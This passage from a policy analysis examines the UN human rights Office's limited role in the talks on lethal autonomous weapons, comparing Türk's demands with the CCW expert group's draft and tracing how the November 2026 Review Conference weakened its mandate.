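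Companies should look for the harm their products may do, prevent it and be accountable for it. The Committee wants measurable safeguards, public reporting and independent verification to counter the industry's secrecy. If military classification limits a company's testing for severe risks, the company should coordinate with national authorities before releasing the product.

The study makes no recommendations to the Office. It mentions the Office's B-Tech project, which advises technology companies on human rights, but finds that standards specific to military technology are still missing.

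### The Office and the Council's response

The Committee's experts wrote the study, and the Office served as their secretariat. Its staff prepared the programme of work for sessions, and its website carried the questionnaire and drafts. The resolution also named the Office among the many bodies whose views the Committee should seek. A director from the Office spoke on behalf of the Secretary-General at the opening of the February 2024 session.

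According to the Geneva Centre (2024), the Office published its own mapping of UN human rights bodies' work on digital technologies, including in armed conflict and the military domain.

The Council discussed the Committee's study in September 2025. Resolution 51/22 had prescribed no further step beyond keeping the matter under consideration. On 25 September India thanked the experts but argued, in *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2025), that humanitarian law, not human rights law, governs the military use of these technologies, and that the CCW was the proper place to discuss them. This is a reasonable objection to the parts of the study about the battlefield, but it does not answer the parts about policing and borders outside armed conflict.

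## How much does the Office count in the Geneva weapons talks?

The Office has no formal power in these talks and rarely appears in their records. Only states can join the CCW, so the Office has no vote and cannot block a consensus. It can still attend the expert group's meetings and argue its case, as other international organisations do.

### When has the Office spoken?

The clearest record comes from New York, where Alex Moorehead of the Office opened the session on legal questions on 12 May 2025, the first of two days of General Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, lists him first among that session's speakers in *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The content of his remarks is harder to establish. UNODA (2025) put the next expert's briefing online but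 nothing from the Office. Ray Acheson (2025) wrote in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2* that representatives of various UN agencies strongly supported a treaty, but did not say whether the Office was one of them.

There is less evidence of the Office's involvement in the Geneva talks. When the CCW's parties debated autonomous weapons on 14 November 2024, the speakers included the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) does not list the Office. That was only one debate, though, and the Office may have spoken at other sessions. Its headquarters are also in Geneva, so its staff could easily talk to delegates in private.

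Organisations can influence the draft's wording without a vote. At the expert group's meeting on 2 September 2026, Mexico's delegate thanked the ICRC for its comments and accepted the term "representativeness" in a paragraph on testing these weapons, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Human Rights Watch gave paragraph-by-paragraph comments on the same draft. The Office is not known to have made a comparable drafting proposal.

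### Human rights law in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has been more receptive to human rights law than the Geneva group. Its resolution 78/241 of December 2023, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons and noted that the Human Rights Council had adopted resolution 51/22 by consensus. The Assembly adopted its own resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Global Issues.

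A year later the UN General Assembly repeated both points in resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and added international criminal law. Stop Killer Robots reported that 161 states supported it. That count is probably from the First Committee, where UN members vote on disarmament texts before the Assembly formally adopts them.

All these passages are in the preambles, and neither resolution gives the Office a task. When the Assembly asked for governments' views in 2023, it listed humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives but did not mention human rights separately.

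Resolution 79/62 set up the consultations at which Moorehead spoke. Officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Acheson reports that human rights issues came up in every session, including the use of autonomous weapons by police and at borders. But the Assembly had specified that the consultations should support the Geneva group's work, so any rules would still have to come from that group.

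### Human rights law in the Geneva draft

The expert group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* lists the draft's main elements, including a characterization of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and restrictions, and accountability. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch objected that the draft covered only armed conflict, although police forces were likely to use these weapons too.

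By 1 September 2026 there was a small opening for human rights law. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty, speaking for the organisation, welcomed a paragraph that referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Supporters of human rights language can read human rights law into "applicable", though opponents can reply that the paragraph names only humanitarian law. Docherty still wanted explicit references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people, but said both could wait for negotiations.

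The table compares that draft with what Türk demanded ten weeks later.

| Türk's demand, 13 November 2026 | The expert group's draft, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A binding treaty | Legal status left open |
| A ban on autonomous weapons that target people | No such ban |
| A ban on weapons that users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control | Provisions to make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
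| Human judgement and responsibility whenever force is used | Human judgement and control, with a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon |

The draft came closest to Türk on human judgement, where it was more specific than he was. But Human Rights Watch had pointed out in 2025 that a way to deactivate a weapon is only useful if the operator has time to use it. On predictability, delegates discussed whether to add qualifiers such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", while Türk wanted users to understand their weapons "fully". The draft did not overlap with Türk's position on targeting people. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026), Human Rights Watch said the draft's prohibitions mostly restated existing humanitarian law, which does not forbid a machine to select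 an enemy fighter.

The group changed even this draft at its last session, which ran into the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the resulting report significantly watered down, though a record number of states now supported negotiations.

Türk published his call for two bans only after the expert group had finished, too late to affect its draft. Human Rights Watch had been asking for one of them, the ban on targeting people, since at least May 2025, and noted then that many states and the ICRC also wanted it. Türk added the support of a senior UN official.

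### Why do some states resist human rights language?

One reason is that the talks take place under the CCW, which regulates weapons in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch itself attributes the focus on humanitarian law to this forum. India made a similar argument against the Advisory Committee's study. According to Acheson, a few delegations at the May 2025 consultations said that these weapons required only "faithful implementation" of humanitarian law.

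Governments probably also have practical reasons. Human rights law sets a stricter test for killing outside armed conflict, and it often lets victims complain to a court or a UN committee. A government may accept limits on what its army buys but not want a weapons treaty to cover its police and border guards. Some that favour the language may also drop it to keep Russia and the United States in the talks.

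Opponents of adding a reference to human rights law have a point about the battlefield, where it might change little. It would matter more for policing, which the CCW largely doesn't cover.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Finding someone to chair the conference was hard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) describes this as unsurprising, because some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings, such as by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. Julien Thöni, a Swiss diplomat, eventually took the job.

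Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiations, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) says the 100 countries supported a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but "rules" seems more accurate because the main proposals combined prohibitions with restrictions.

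The conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. Thöni confirmed that states had settled on "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate" (AFP, in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

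The drafts in between are known mainly from Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, whose founder criticised the outcome, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. His account is detailed and fits the agency reports, but outsiders cannot easily check it. He gives this sequence:

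- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states even supported a one-year deadline.
- By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute, surrounded all the operative parts. Delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
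- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed sure what that was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols of its own.
- That night the text changed to a plain "protocol", then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to one with binding and non-binding "elements".
- At around 2:00, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.
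- By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The final mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold reports hearsay from the corridors that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

The change of verb may matter less than the other losses. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. A mandate for a "protocol" would have settled the legal form, whereas an "instrument" could be a political declaration. The mandate also drops "prohibitions and restrictions", so it doesn't commit anyone to forbidding anything.

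As Løvold writes, Russia and the United States got a process in which either can veto binding rules. But the consensus rule already gave them that veto, and the stronger mandate would not have taken it away.

The mandate also leaves little room for Türk's proposed ban on targeting people, which goes beyond humanitarian law. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate rather than ban.

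Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN's disarmament office, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

Neither Türk nor his Office is known to have reacted publicly to the result, and none of these four news reports quotes them on it. Reuters listed the Secretary-General, the pope and the Red Cross as having called for binding rules but left out Türk, who had called for them eight days earlier.

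### Where could states go next?

The CCW's advantage is that its parties include all the major military powers, as the expert group's Dutch chair stressed in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. If those powers joined a protocol, it would bind many of the states that build autonomous weapons. The preparatory work is also well advanced. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

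Any party can still block the instrument in 2028 or its adoption as a protocol. A state can also allow a protocol to be adopted and then not join it. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) said the parties were unlikely to agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and they did not agree on one in November. The campaign had nevertheless advised governments in August to seek a mandate at the Review Conference (Stop Killer Robots 2026), and the ICRC gave the same advice. Supporters of a treaty can therefore say that they tried the CCW first.

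The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots says that every state has a seat in the Assembly and that the 2025 consultations gave human rights law more attention than it had received in Geneva. A treaty from the Assembly could cover police and border forces, and the Office would probably have more to contribute, though it would still have no vote.

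It is less clear that the Assembly's majority wants to take over. In its 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation". Supporting such a resolution is a much smaller step than leaving the CCW. Acheson reports that in May 2025 Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected to any parallel work. Australia, speaking for 21 states, said a process outside the expert group would take them "backwards rather than forwards". The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the others, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

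The third option is for willing states to hold their own conference, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready for a process outside the current UN framework. A separate conference would probably be the fastest route to a strong treaty, since governments that reject a ban on targeting people could stay away.

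They would then not be bound by it. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty adopted by vote in the General Assembly would have the same weakness. Such a treaty could still stop its members from buying autonomous weapons or supplying parts for them, and make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. Its effect would depend partly on the 21 states, several of which have large arms industries. Five of them, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, have recently left the landmine treaty and seem unlikely to give up a weapon that Russia keeps.

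The objection is weaker for policing. Mexico, for example, could bar its police from using armed quadcopters that select their own targets, and people in Mexico would be safer from these weapons whether or not Russia signed.
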